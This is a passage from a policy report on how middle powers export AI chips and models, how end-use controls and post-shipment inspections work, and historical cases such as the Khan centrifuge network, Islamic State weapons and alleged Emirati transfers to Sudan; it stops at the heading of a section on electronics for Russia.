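# Exports of AI models and chips by middle powers, and the limits of end-use controls

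## What middle powers export and what an end-use control is

The most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China, but other countries also take part in the trade. Some train their own models, some host the data centers in which models run, and some lie on the routes by which AI chips reach their buyers. Writers on AI policy call many of these countries middle powers. What they sell or pass on can give the buyer a dangerous capability, meaning a model's ability to materially help its user cause mass harm, chiefly through cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, or military operations. Exporting governments, above all the United States, try to prevent this partly through end-use controls, which are legal limits on what a buyer may do with an exported good, or on who may use it, after delivery.

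### Which countries count

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is, and neither have writers on AI. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) defines middle powers as countries that have substantial institutions and industry but cannot develop frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Chatham House, the London policy institute, uses the term more loosely for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still want a say in how the technology develops. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition, a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has enough of a market, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy models there. It sets the frontier at 10^26 training operations, the threshold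 in a 2025 California statute, and relies on outside estimates of what each developer had trained by 30 July 2026.

On that test, France and Canada are boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, and the two countries count as middle powers only because both companies' estimated compute (the computing power used to train or run models) is below the threshold. Mistral promotes itself as a frontier company, and one sufficiently large training run would move France out of the group.

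The lists differ too. Schwab and colleagues include Kenya, Nigeria and Peru but not Saudi Arabia, while Chatham House's table includes Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Vietnam but not Kenya, Nigeria or Peru. Neither includes Malaysia, although it is important to the movement of chips. Both lists are samples for particular studies, so an omission proves little. For exports, what a country can supply matters more than its rank in AI, so a broad definition is more useful. A middle power, in this sense, is a country outside the United States and China with enough money, industry or position to make, host or pass on advanced AI.

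### Maker, host and transit point

A maker trains models and offers them to users abroad, as Mistral does. Middle-power makers produce a modest number of models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a South Korean ministry's count of notable models released in 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

A host country supplies land, electricity and permits for data centers that run mostly on foreign chips. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has a deal with American partners to house a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, which will be OpenAI's first Stargate site outside the United States.

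A transit point has the ports, distributors and trading firms through which hardware passes. Malaysia is one in the view of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules for dual-use goods (civilian products or technologies that also have military or weapons uses). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), on 19 November 2026 BIS imposed new license requirements on advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-headquartered buyers. BIS cited the risk of diversion, which means passing an exported good to a user or use that the license or rules did not allow. Transshipment, or shipment through a third country on the way to the final destination, may be a means of diversion or entirely lawful.

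One country can hold several of these roles. Mistral now also hosts other developers' models and sells computing capacity in Europe, and France is working with Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, to build what Chatham House describes as Europe's largest AI campus. Singapore develops SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, and is also on the November list. This overlap makes control harder, because chips imported for hosting can be used to train a model that is then exported.

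### Three ways for capability to leave

The first kind of export is resold hardware. The server crosses the border with all its computing power. The seller knows the order, the payment and the declared destination. After delivery, it knows only what the buyer reports or a visiting inspector finds, and it ordinarily cannot stop the chips from working. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the US Export Administration Regulations, contains a partial exception. Some hardware needs a software key to run, or a new key when the license to use it expires, and the key requires the same authorization as the hardware. If a buyer is added to a US restricted-party list after delivery, the next key may need an export license even though the original sale did not. This control covers only products that depend on such keys.

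When chips are rented, they stay where they are, and a customer in another country sends in programs and data and gets results back. The results may include the weights of a newly trained model. These are the numbers learned in training, and a copy of them is enough to run the model. The data center's operator can see who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can close the account. The company that sold the chips to the operator sees none of this. BIS (2026) gave remote access through data centers in third countries as the reason for its November rule, since earlier controls focused on physical shipment.

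A model can also be exported without chips, and the developer's control over its use then depends on whether it serves the model or hands over a copy. If the developer serves the model, only questions and answers cross the border. The developer can log them and can withdraw the service, as Anthropic did in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it turned the models off for everyone, including American customers, until the government lifted the controls.

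A developer cannot switch off copies of its model that other people run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. That would make it an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Until the weights are released, a company in Moonshot's position can still withdraw its model, much as Anthropic did. Afterwards, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot see what they do with it.

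### The legal vocabulary

American rules matter most in this trade because they cover so many advanced chips, wherever they are made. An item can be "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations without needing a license, which is the government's permission for a particular sale. Whether a sale needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use.

A list-based control depends on what the item is. The US Commerce Control List describes goods by their technical properties, and the entry for AI chips, numbered 3A090, depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

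TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. It also multiplies by bit length because chips handle shorter numbers faster, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP at either length. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000, more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest part of the entry begins. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also falls in that part if its TPP is high enough relative to its area.

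Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for AI training, has a TPP close to the one in this example. Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. By TPP, a thousand chips rated at 32,000 equal roughly 2,000 H100-equivalents. TPP is a theoretical peak, though, and a working cluster delivers less.

An end-user control depends on who receives the item. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) covers several, including the Entity List, which names foreign parties to which exports need a license. Others depend on who owns the recipient. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, advanced chips have needed a license anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In May 2025, BIS decided to stop enforcing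 its AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation on the worldwide spread of chips and models, and exporters were unsure whether the license requirement still applied. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did.

In the narrow legal sense, an end-use control depends on what the item is for. Under BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a seller needs a license if it has "knowledge", at the time of the export or later transfer, that the item is going to a listed use. A seller who learns of the use a year later therefore did not breach that provision by making the sale.

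In practice the two kinds overlap. The November 2026 rule is an end-use control on chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute, but the restriction depends on whether the customers are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Both kinds are therefore often called end-use controls, and this report does the same.

After the first sale, an item can be re-exported, meaning sent from one foreign country to another, or transferred in-country, meaning its end user or end use changes within one country. Goods that pass through a country on the way to a known destination legally count as exports to that destination, so a server shipped to China through Singapore is an export to China. If a Singaporean company buys the server and later sells it to China, that sale is a re-export, and the Singaporean company is responsible for getting a license.

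### How American law covers foreign-made goods

The United States can require a license for a Singaporean company's sale because of the item being sold. American-made goods remain under the regulations wherever they go, and two other rules cover foreign-made goods. Under the first, a foreign product that contains controlled American parts generally falls under the regulations if those parts exceed 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent if it is going to one of a few embargoed countries. For some items, any amount of controlled American content is enough.

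The foreign-direct product rules go further, because they can cover a product that contains no American parts. They apply if the product results directly from specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment does. For advanced AI chips, the rule applies to every destination. A chip made on such equipment in Taiwan for a buyer in Malaysia is therefore subject to American law even if it never enters the United States. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing Japanese models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Brookings notes will remain exposed to US jurisdiction.

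In January 2025 BIS extended this logic to models. It put the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models on the control list, and a matching foreign direct product rule covers weights that a developer abroad trains on controlled chips, including later fine-tuned versions. The rule in effect treats the data center as a plant and the model as its product. This text was still in the regulations in April 2026, but it belongs to the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS does not enforce. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was a separate directive to one company. Software that its owner has made available to the public without restriction counts as "published" and is generally no longer subject to the regulations.

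Middle powers have their own export control lists. Japan added advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September 2024. One of the strictest American content rules for this equipment does not apply if the country that first exported the machine already controls it, which suggests that the US government accepts a partner's controls as a substitute for its own.

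### At the border and after it

Officials can do most of the checking for a list-based control on one day. They compare the chip's TPP, which doesn't change over time, with the threshold and read the destination on the form. US license applications for AI chips must also state the total TPP and include a purchase order, according to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduces them, and BIS generally limits the license to the quantity ordered.

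An end-use condition has to hold for as long as the chip is useful, and almost any breach would happen after export and abroad. A change of end user or end use within one country is itself a transfer, so a chip can be diverted without being moved. Customs officers at a port cannot confirm, for example, that a buyer will meet the conditions Baker McKenzie lists for chips going to China. The buyer must screen its customers, block remote access by prohibited users and secure the building. If it rents out computing power, it must not pass weights trained on the chips to anyone the license does not name, unless BIS authorizes it.

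Enforcing an end-use control therefore requires further checks abroad. The Commerce Department has statutory authority to carry them out before it grants a license and after the goods arrive, but BIS commits its officials to act, as far as possible, consistently with the host government's laws. A US end-use control on a chip in Johor or Abu Dhabi therefore depends partly on a government that did not write it and may lose business by helping to enforce it. The practical question is which of the three routes (resale, rental or the transfer of a model) such a control can reach, and how much it would burden the seller, the host country and the lawful users who share the same machines.

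## How governments check goods after delivery

The United States began inspecting exported arms in 1990, and by 2022 at least 13 countries had either carried out such inspections or provided for them in law, according to *Post-shipment On-site Inspections* (Bromley, Héau and Maletta, 2022), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. BIS does similar work, which it calls end-use checks, for dual-use goods, including AI chips. An official visits or inquires to see whether a good is where the buyer said it would be and whether the buyer is using it as declared.

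### One export, step by step

An arms sale typically begins with an **end-user certificate**, which the importing government issues to name the agency that will receive the weapons. The exporting country's licensing office reads it alongside the application. A dishonest buyer can forge the certificate or mislead the official who signs it. A genuine certificate can also contain a false promise, which the office cannot detect from the document alone. Companies that buy dual-use goods make similar statements about themselves.

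The right to inspect usually also comes from the certificate. The importing state has to consent twice, once to a clause allowing inspection and again when the inspectors ask to come. Bromley and colleagues report that importing states have refused the United States at both stages. Spain words its clause as a promise to cooperate with Spanish export authorities, partly because importing governments find the word "inspection" offensive.

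Before granting a license, officials may make a **pre-license check** to confirm that the buyer exists and is what it claims to be. The State Department, which licenses commercial arms exports, screens the parties on each application against a watch list of about 295,000 names. The screening produced 173,514 matches in fiscal year 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but the department began checks on just over 390 authorizations or requests. A buyer can avoid a match by founding a new company and pass a visit from officials by renting a real office.

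The licensing officer then sets the **license conditions**, such as the quantity, permitted users and permitted use. BIS handled about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. Its officers rely largely on what the applicant tells them, so a buyer can misstate the purpose or leave out the actual user. Many controlled goods need no license for their declared destination, so no officer sets conditions for those sales, although BIS can still select the shipments for a check.

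Delivery produces invoices and shipping records, and some exporting governments also ask for a certificate confirming arrival. Before a visit, BIS analysts try to get the license, invoice, shipping papers and a description or photographs of the product from the exporter, so that the inspector knows what to look for. A buyer can take delivery at the declared address and forward the goods the next day without falsifying any of these records.

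In a **post-shipment inspection**, an officer goes to the site, looks for the goods and asks about their use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells the host government, the company or both in advance, and Germany has to agree the time and place with the importing country, according to GRIP (2021), a Brussels peace research group. Advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to bring the goods back or borrow similar ones, and US prosecutors allege that an inspection was staged in the Super Micro server case. Comparing serial numbers makes such deception harder.

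The BIS officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision. "Favorable" means that the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means that there are signs it is not. "Unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or the officer could not find the company.

A buyer who wants to pass the goods on needs **consent to retransfer**, from the State Department for American arms and from BIS for dual-use goods whose re-export requires a license. Officials judge the request mainly on the buyer's account of the new user. If a buyer commits the simplest fraud and doesn't ask, the agencies depend on somebody noticing. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an American official who noticed markings on US-supplied vehicles that suggested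 they had gone to an unauthorized unit.

A company can be penalized with a place on a watch list, the loss of future licenses, a fine or prosecution. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists 53 administrative cases, with about $108 million in civil penalties, and 65 criminal convictions. Several of the convictions were for drug trafficking or money laundering and had little to do with sensitive technology. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, which is long enough for a front company to disappear and return under another name.

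### The inspection programs compared

| Program | Goods covered | Latest volume | Adverse results | People and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern (State Department) | Arms that companies export under license | Over 350 cases closed, fiscal 2025 | 27% unfavorable | 10 staff, nearly $2 million a year (as of 2022) |
| Golden Sentry (Pentagon) | Arms sold or given by the US government | Quarterly routine checks; yearly inventory of the most sensitive items | 158 possible violations on file, February 2025 | Military cooperation offices at US diplomatic posts |
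| BIS end-use checks | Dual-use goods and some firearms | 1,840 checks, fiscal 2025 | 20% unfavorable or unverified in checks related to Russia and Belarus, fiscal 2022–23 | 11 export control officers abroad (as of 2025) |
| German and Swiss inspections | Selected arms, mainly small arms in Germany's case | Typically 5–10 a year in each country (as of 2022) | Not comparable | One or two officials in each country |

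The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported that 30 percent of Blue Lantern cases were unfavorable in fiscal 2022. The share was more than a third in 2024 and fell to 27 percent in 2025. The most common reason in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In 29 cases, officials had derogatory information about a party or thought it unreliable. They could not confirm the order or the receipt of the goods in 20 cases, or the existence of the foreign party in nine. Storage was insecure in five. These counts add up to more than the number of unfavorable cases, so some cases must have had more than one cause.

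None of the five reasons proves diversion. Blue Lantern also includes checks made before shipment, when the goods could not yet have been diverted. The regional rates are too unstable to support strong conclusions. In South and Central Asia, the unfavorable rate rose from 17 percent to 50 percent in one year, but the region accounted for only 4 percent of the checks begun in 2025, or around 16.

Golden Sentry works differently because American military staff are already stationed in the buyer's country. Each office must do at least one routine check a quarter, often while visiting a base for another purpose. For specially designated items, such as certain missiles and night vision devices, staff must count every item by serial number each year and examine the storage site. These checks are far more thorough than any BIS applies to chips, but access remains a problem. Since 2022 the Pentagon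 has allowed partners in hostile environments to do the inventory themselves and report the results. According to The Intercept (2025), Pentagon auditors first criticized the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine, then found marked improvement after the United States added staff and checks.

The European programs are far smaller. Germany began by inspecting small arms sold outside the EU, NATO and countries it treats as equivalent. Switzerland arranges visits through its embassies and sometimes asks the importing state to gather the weapons in one place. When the Swiss find a problem, they may help the buyer improve its storage instead of refusing the next license. Some governments considered inspections but decided against them, partly because a visit shows only where the weapons were on that day. One European state ran a pilot and concluded that it could not afford to continue.

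### What happened when the buyers went to war

Most of these programs look for missing goods. It is harder to tell whether a buyer is misusing goods it still has, and the war in Yemen was a test case. A Saudi-led coalition that included the United Arab Emirates began fighting there in 2015. The UN estimates that coalition airstrikes had killed or injured more than 18,000 civilians by August 2021. From fiscal year 2015 through 2021, the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion in military support for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, most of it arms and services that they bought.

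GAO's *Yemen* (2022) draws on sales data, agency documents and interviews with officials in Washington, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. It found that US agencies had investigated some suspected transfers. One inquiry concerned armored vehicles that the Emirates had allegedly given to partners in Yemen without permission. The State Department considers that matter closed. Another concerned two anti-tank missiles that Saudi Arabia had allegedly air-dropped in 2015 and lost control of.

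The auditors found almost no evidence that US agencies had checked how the equipment was used. The American military offices in the two countries had not filed any reports of US equipment being used against anything other than a legitimate military target, and the State Department could not show that it had investigated any such incident. UN investigators, meanwhile, had published detailed accounts of dozens of coalition strikes that killed or injured civilians, including people at weddings and funerals. GAO did not establish which weapons had hit which targets, but it criticized the responsible agencies for not trying to find out.

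Pentagon officials told the auditors that Golden Sentry was never designed to track how partners use weapons in operations, because the partners are sovereign states and information about operations is hard to get. Neither department's policy defined "misuse". The military office in Saudi Arabia said that it did not track whether equipment had been used in Yemen, and that it generally ignored past use when preparing new sales. I find the officials' practical point reasonable, but it implies that there was no working check on the promise about use.

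WTOP (2022), a Washington news station, reported that the State Department's comptroller disputed GAO's overall conclusion and wrote that the department had supplied documents showing its oversight. GAO replied that the documents did not change its view. State and the Pentagon nevertheless agreed to write guidance. State issued its procedure for reports of civilian harm in August 2023, and GAO closed that recommendation. The Pentagon's guidance was still under review in February 2026. The Pentagon also agreed to assess whether its training had reduced civilian harm, but in March 2026 its officials said they had had to shift priorities.

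GAO's 2025 audit examined how the government handles reported problems. The Pentagon's tracker held 158 possible violations worldwide, and for 76 of them it had no information on the status or findings of State's investigation. In one case, an adversary had obtained American equipment that included an anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the case as closed, but the responsible official told GAO that he had not investigated it. State has reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO also looked more closely at 12 incidents in 12 countries and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation. A Pentagon official said that staff might not report poorly secured night vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country. State agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations.

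Confirming that a buyer still has the goods reveals even less about their use when the goods are AI chips. An inspector who finds a chip in the declared rack still does not know whose program it is running.

### Eleven officers for the world

BIS completed 1,840 checks across 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and all but 54 of the checks took place after shipment. Export control officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of them. According to the findings of a House bill, reproduced on Congress.wiki, there were 11 of these officers as of 2025, and dozens of countries were not assigned to any of them. If that number held all year, each officer did nearly 150 checks on average, or about three a week, often across several countries. Agents based in the United States and other Commerce staff do the rest. In an audit of firearms exports, GAO objected that some of those other staff had no guidance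 on how to do the checks.

Money is only part of the explanation. BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but GAO found that it had no long-term workforce plan. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes significant staff turnover since the start of 2025. Congress has recently provided more money for officers abroad.

The Commerce Department's own auditors doubt that BIS chooses its checks well. For the *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026), the department's Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight analysts who select checks related to Russia and Belarus. Most did not know about the bureau's targeting guide or did not use it. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. The analysts worked by hand through spreadsheets and millions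 of shipping records, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

Follow-up was also weak. Of 94 unverified checks, 15 never led to an entry on the BIS watch list, and another 23 led to one only after more than a year. In the period under review, BIS had opened 290 cases relating to Russia or Belarus and had closed seven.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined checks on exports to China and Hong Kong. The bureau (BIS) had selected 642 shipments for post-shipment checks over five years, out of about 9.35 million exports. Of those checks, 99 were still open, including 23 for which nobody had made the visit. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. Because other files had not been reviewed, analysts had failed to add the Chinese parties in 13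 unsatisfactory checks to the watch list. BIS accepted the audit's two recommendations.

Auditors found that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exports. BIS rightly objects that total exports are the wrong denominator, because most American exports, such as soybeans, fall outside its jurisdiction or pose no security risk. But it also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a numerical target would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets annual targets for checks. Without an estimate of the number of risky shipments, neither BIS nor the auditors can say what share of them BIS checks.

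### What a small number of checks can find

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose that an exporting country sends out 1,000 controlled shipments in a year and that buyers divert 5 percent of them, or 50. Inspectors pick 2 percent of the shipments at random, which gives them 20 visits. A visit to a diverted shipment exposes the diversion 70 percent of the time, since some buyers stage a convincing show. The expected number of cases found is

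20 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.7.

The inspectors expect to find less than one of the 50 cases. Each visit has a 3.5 percent chance of exposing a diversion, so the chance that all 20 visits find none is about (1 − 0.035)^20, or 49 percent. In about half of all years, then, the inspectors would report a clean record. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case, they would need more than 80 visits.

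Now suppose that analysts can pick out 100 suspicious shipments, perhaps because the buyer is new or the route makes no commercial sense, and that 30 of the 50 diversions are among them. If the inspectors spend all 20 visits on this group, they expect to find

20 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 4.2 cases.

That is six times as many for the same travel budget, which is a strong argument for targeting. It also explains why the auditors cared so much about how the analysts chose.

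The drawback is that the results no longer describe the trade as a whole. In this example, 21 percent of visits expose a diversion, while the true rate is 5 percent. Nobody can calculate the true rate from the visit results, because the inspectors never visit the other 900 shipments, which contain 20 diversions. If those 900 contained no diversions, the overall rate would be 3 percent, and if they contained 100, it would be 13 percent, but the inspectors would expect to find 4.2 cases either way.

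An adverse rating often means something other than diversion. Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, officers rated 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS cites the combined share, almost 20 percent, as evidence that its checks work. But only the 38 unfavorable checks, under 6 percent of the total, involved positive signs of noncompliance. The unverified cases may include outright fraud, but they may also include a company that moved offices. Favorable ratings can also be wrong, because a buyer may stage a successful inspection.

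BIS also has no comparison for its 20 percent rate, which shows good targeting only if checks on randomly chosen shipments would produce a lower one. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the bureau has no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance. BIS could get a comparison by reserving some visits for a random sample, but the sample could not be very small. Even if twenty random visits found nothing, the diversion rate could still be nearly 20 percent.

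If inspectors made 200 random visits, about a ninth of what BIS does in a year, they would expect to find seven diversions at the example's rates. From that they could estimate that buyers divert somewhere between 2 and 10 percent of shipments. If they visited 200 suspicious shipments instead, they would expect to find about 42 diversions, so getting the estimate would mean catching about 35 fewer.

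## How arms, dual-use goods and spyware escaped end-use controls

Intelligence officers, field researchers, economists and journalists uncovered the best-documented cases of goods escaping export controls, with little help from end-use inspectors. Each of their methods has limits. Investigators can trace a captured rocket, but this tells them little about how many others took the same route. Economists can use national trade figures to estimate how much was diverted in total, though they can rarely identify a specific illegal shipment.

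### Centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) recounts that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment program, brought centrifuge designs and a list of parts suppliers home from a Dutch plant in 1975. He later used his buying network to sell the technology abroad. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, reports that Iran and North Korea were customers before Libya ordered a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges. That plant needed roughly a million parts.

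The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) gives the most detailed account of where many of those parts came from. In 2001 Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan, brought an order to Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff. The staff believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, equipped the factory with machine tools from Britain, France and Taiwan, and Scomi bought 300 metric tons of aluminum from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. Between December 2002 and August 2003 the factory sent 14 types of part to Dubai in four shipments. Tinner took back the drawings whenever the workers finished a part, and many workers said he also erased the copies on the company's computer.

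In Dubai the network relabeled the cargo "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, according to a New York Times account on the website of the PBS program Frontline/World. The ship put in at Taranto, Italy, on 4 October 2003, and American and Italian officials had five containers removed. The Malaysian police list about 25,400 parts from those containers, including 2,208 casings.

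The officials knew which containers to take because the CIA had penetrated the factory and followed the shipment by satellite. No licensing officer had a chance to stop it. Malaysia's atomic energy law did not cover such parts, and the police concluded that the factory had broken no law. Malaysian nuclear experts could not confirm from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge, because many industrial machines use similar ones. Braun and Chyba report that the intelligence operation missed Turkish-supplied motors and frequency converters, which stayed aboard the BBC China until officials discovered them when the ship docked in Tripoli in March 2004.

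The police account calls for caution because much of it rests on Tahir's own statements, and the factory's majority shareholder was the son of Malaysia's prime minister, as the Taipei Times (2004) reported. The police also described the aluminum as uncontrolled, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes a June 2002 invoice for high-strength tubes meant for centrifuge rotors, an item that appears on nuclear-related lists. The invoice was addressed to Tinner, so the factory's managers may still have known nothing. They had little money at stake in any case, since the contract was worth about $3.4 million, while the network earned an estimated $100 million from the Libyan purchases.

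Braun and Chyba generalized from this case. Nuclear export controls depend on a first tier of suppliers, the members of the formal nuclear exporters' groups. Other states, and the companies in them, make up a second tier. As second-tier countries learn to make components, they can trade with each other for what they lack. North Korea, for example, apparently supplied missiles to Pakistan in return for enrichment technology. Such trades make a weapons program cheaper and faster, leave other governments less time to react, and reduce the effect of a first-tier supplier's refusal. Braun and Chyba thought that if these "proliferation rings" developed unchecked, export controls would eventually become moot, and governments would have to work harder on the reasons countries want such weapons.

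Libya's order only partly supports this, because the Malaysian factory depended on European machine tools, a German company's metal and a Swiss consultant, so first-tier suppliers were still supplying the second tier. Controls also sometimes worked. In 2001 North Korean agents reportedly bought aluminum tubes from a German company using papers that named a Chinese aircraft maker as the destination, and authorities tracked the shipment and stopped it in Egypt. According to RUSI, no comparable network has appeared in the two decades since the seizure, although Iran and North Korea have kept buying parts for themselves.

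RUSI notes that much of Libya's equipment was barely unpacked, which some accounts attribute to a lack of state capacity. Iran received drawings and sample machines in the late 1980s and has since developed at least ten models of centrifuge. How much Khan's help contributed to that is still disputed, but the designs seem to have helped Iran, which had the capacity to use them, more than the parts helped Libya.

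### Rockets that governments bought and passed on

Khan's customers used companies to conceal their purchases, but in the Syrian war the governments that had signed the end-user certificates passed the goods on themselves. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) is the fullest study of how this happened. Between July 2014 and November 2017, the London group's investigators spent 111 days examining arms that Iraqi and Kurdish forces had taken from Islamic State fighters, and documented 1,832 weapons and 40,984 units of ammunition. They then sent the serial or lot numbers of selected items to the producing countries and asked who had bought them.

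The United States and Saudi Arabia both bought Soviet-pattern weapons from Bulgaria, and the United States also bought them from Romania. These purchases came with a promise not to pass the weapons on without the seller's consent, but both buyers then apparently sent them to opposition forces in Syria. Bulgaria exported one anti-tank missile to the US Army on 12 December 2015, and 59 days later Iraqi police recovered its launch tube from Islamic State fighters in Ramadi.

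In December 2014 Romania delivered 9,252 rockets to the US Army under a certificate that barred re-export. An Islamic State video from July 2016 shows a crate from one of those lots, captured from a Syrian opposition force that the United States had armed and trained. Investigators found rockets from the same lot in Tal Afar and Mosul. Rockets from a Bulgarian lot, whose certificate reserved it for the Royal Saudi Land Forces, were also found in Fallujah and Mosul, some still in their polythene wrapping.

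Neither government had answered the group's trace requests when it published its findings. Inspecting the buyer's depot would not have prevented these transfers, because the buyer itself chose to make them. The United States runs the largest program for checking that other countries keep their American arms, but it had broken its own promise to suppliers to keep the arms they sold it.

Conflict Armament Research's tracing of Islamic State weapons proves individual breaches but cannot measure their scale. Small-caliber rounds made up almost 93 percent of the ammunition, and most were no longer in the boxes that carry lot numbers. In Syria, the investigators could work only in Kurdish-held territory. Islamic State fighters had also captured large stocks from the Iraqi army and probably from the Syrian army. Conflict Armament Research calls unauthorized retransfer a significant source of the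 group's arms but gives no percentage. It also could not have calculated what share of certified exports was diverted, because it examined only weapons that had already reached the front.

### The Emirates, Libya and Sudan

The same kind of tracing now implicates the United Arab Emirates, which denies the allegations. In November 2024 forces allied with Sudan's army seized a convoy in North Darfur that had entered from Libya with supplies for the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that has fought the army since April 2023. Fighters posted pictures of the cargo, including 81 mm mortar rounds with a legible serial number. TimesLIVE's *UN panel investigates UAE links to seized weapons in Darfur* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that Bulgaria told the UN experts who monitor the sanctions on Sudan that it had shipped rounds with that number to the Emirati military in 2019.

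This is unusually good evidence, because the exporting government identified the declared buyer. It doesn't show who moved the rounds out of Emirati hands, or when. Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher*, published in May 2026, reports three cases in which equipment from Emirati military stocks appears to have reached the RSF in violation of end-user agreements. It also presents evidence that an Abu Dhabi security company with links to the ruling family hired Colombian fighters, who passed through Emirati military sites on their way to Sudan. Human Rights Watch had earlier documented Emirati money and weapons going to armed groups in Libya.

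The claims about British equipment are harder to judge. Middle East Eye's *RSF used UK military equipment* relies on dossiers compiled by the Sudanese army, a party to the war. They include photographs of small-arms target devices from former RSF sites around Khartoum. allAfrica's *UN Accuses UAE of Funnelling British-Made Arms to Militias*, from October 2025, extends the allegation to Somalia and Libya. The British Foreign Office replied that it assesses every license for the risk of diversion.

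The Emirati government says that it arms neither side in Sudan's war. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the UAE Assistant Minister for Security and Military Affairs* (May 2025) points out that the UN experts' latest report made no findings against the UAE. It adds that a howitzer seen in Sudan had been on the international market for nearly a decade, so other countries could have supplied it. DAWN, a campaign group, maintains in *Impose Arms Embargo on UAE for Aiding in Sudan Genocide* that the same experts identified UAE-linked supply lines through Chad and Libya. The two claims are compatible, since experts can trace a route through a country without attributing the shipments to its government. The howitzer argument has some merit for a weapon that several armies own, but it does not explain the Bulgarian rounds.

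No court has settled the matter, and the International Court of Justice dismissed Sudan's case for lack of jurisdiction. *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan* (Ata, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Emirates rejected a further UN report about their role. A month later, Britain called for the UN experts' report on Darfur to be published. allAfrica's *UK Call to Publish Darfur Experts' Report Raises Questions Over Military Exports* (2026) reports that an adviser to Sudan's military-led government objected in response that Britain was still licensing military exports to the Emirates.

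### Electronics for Russia

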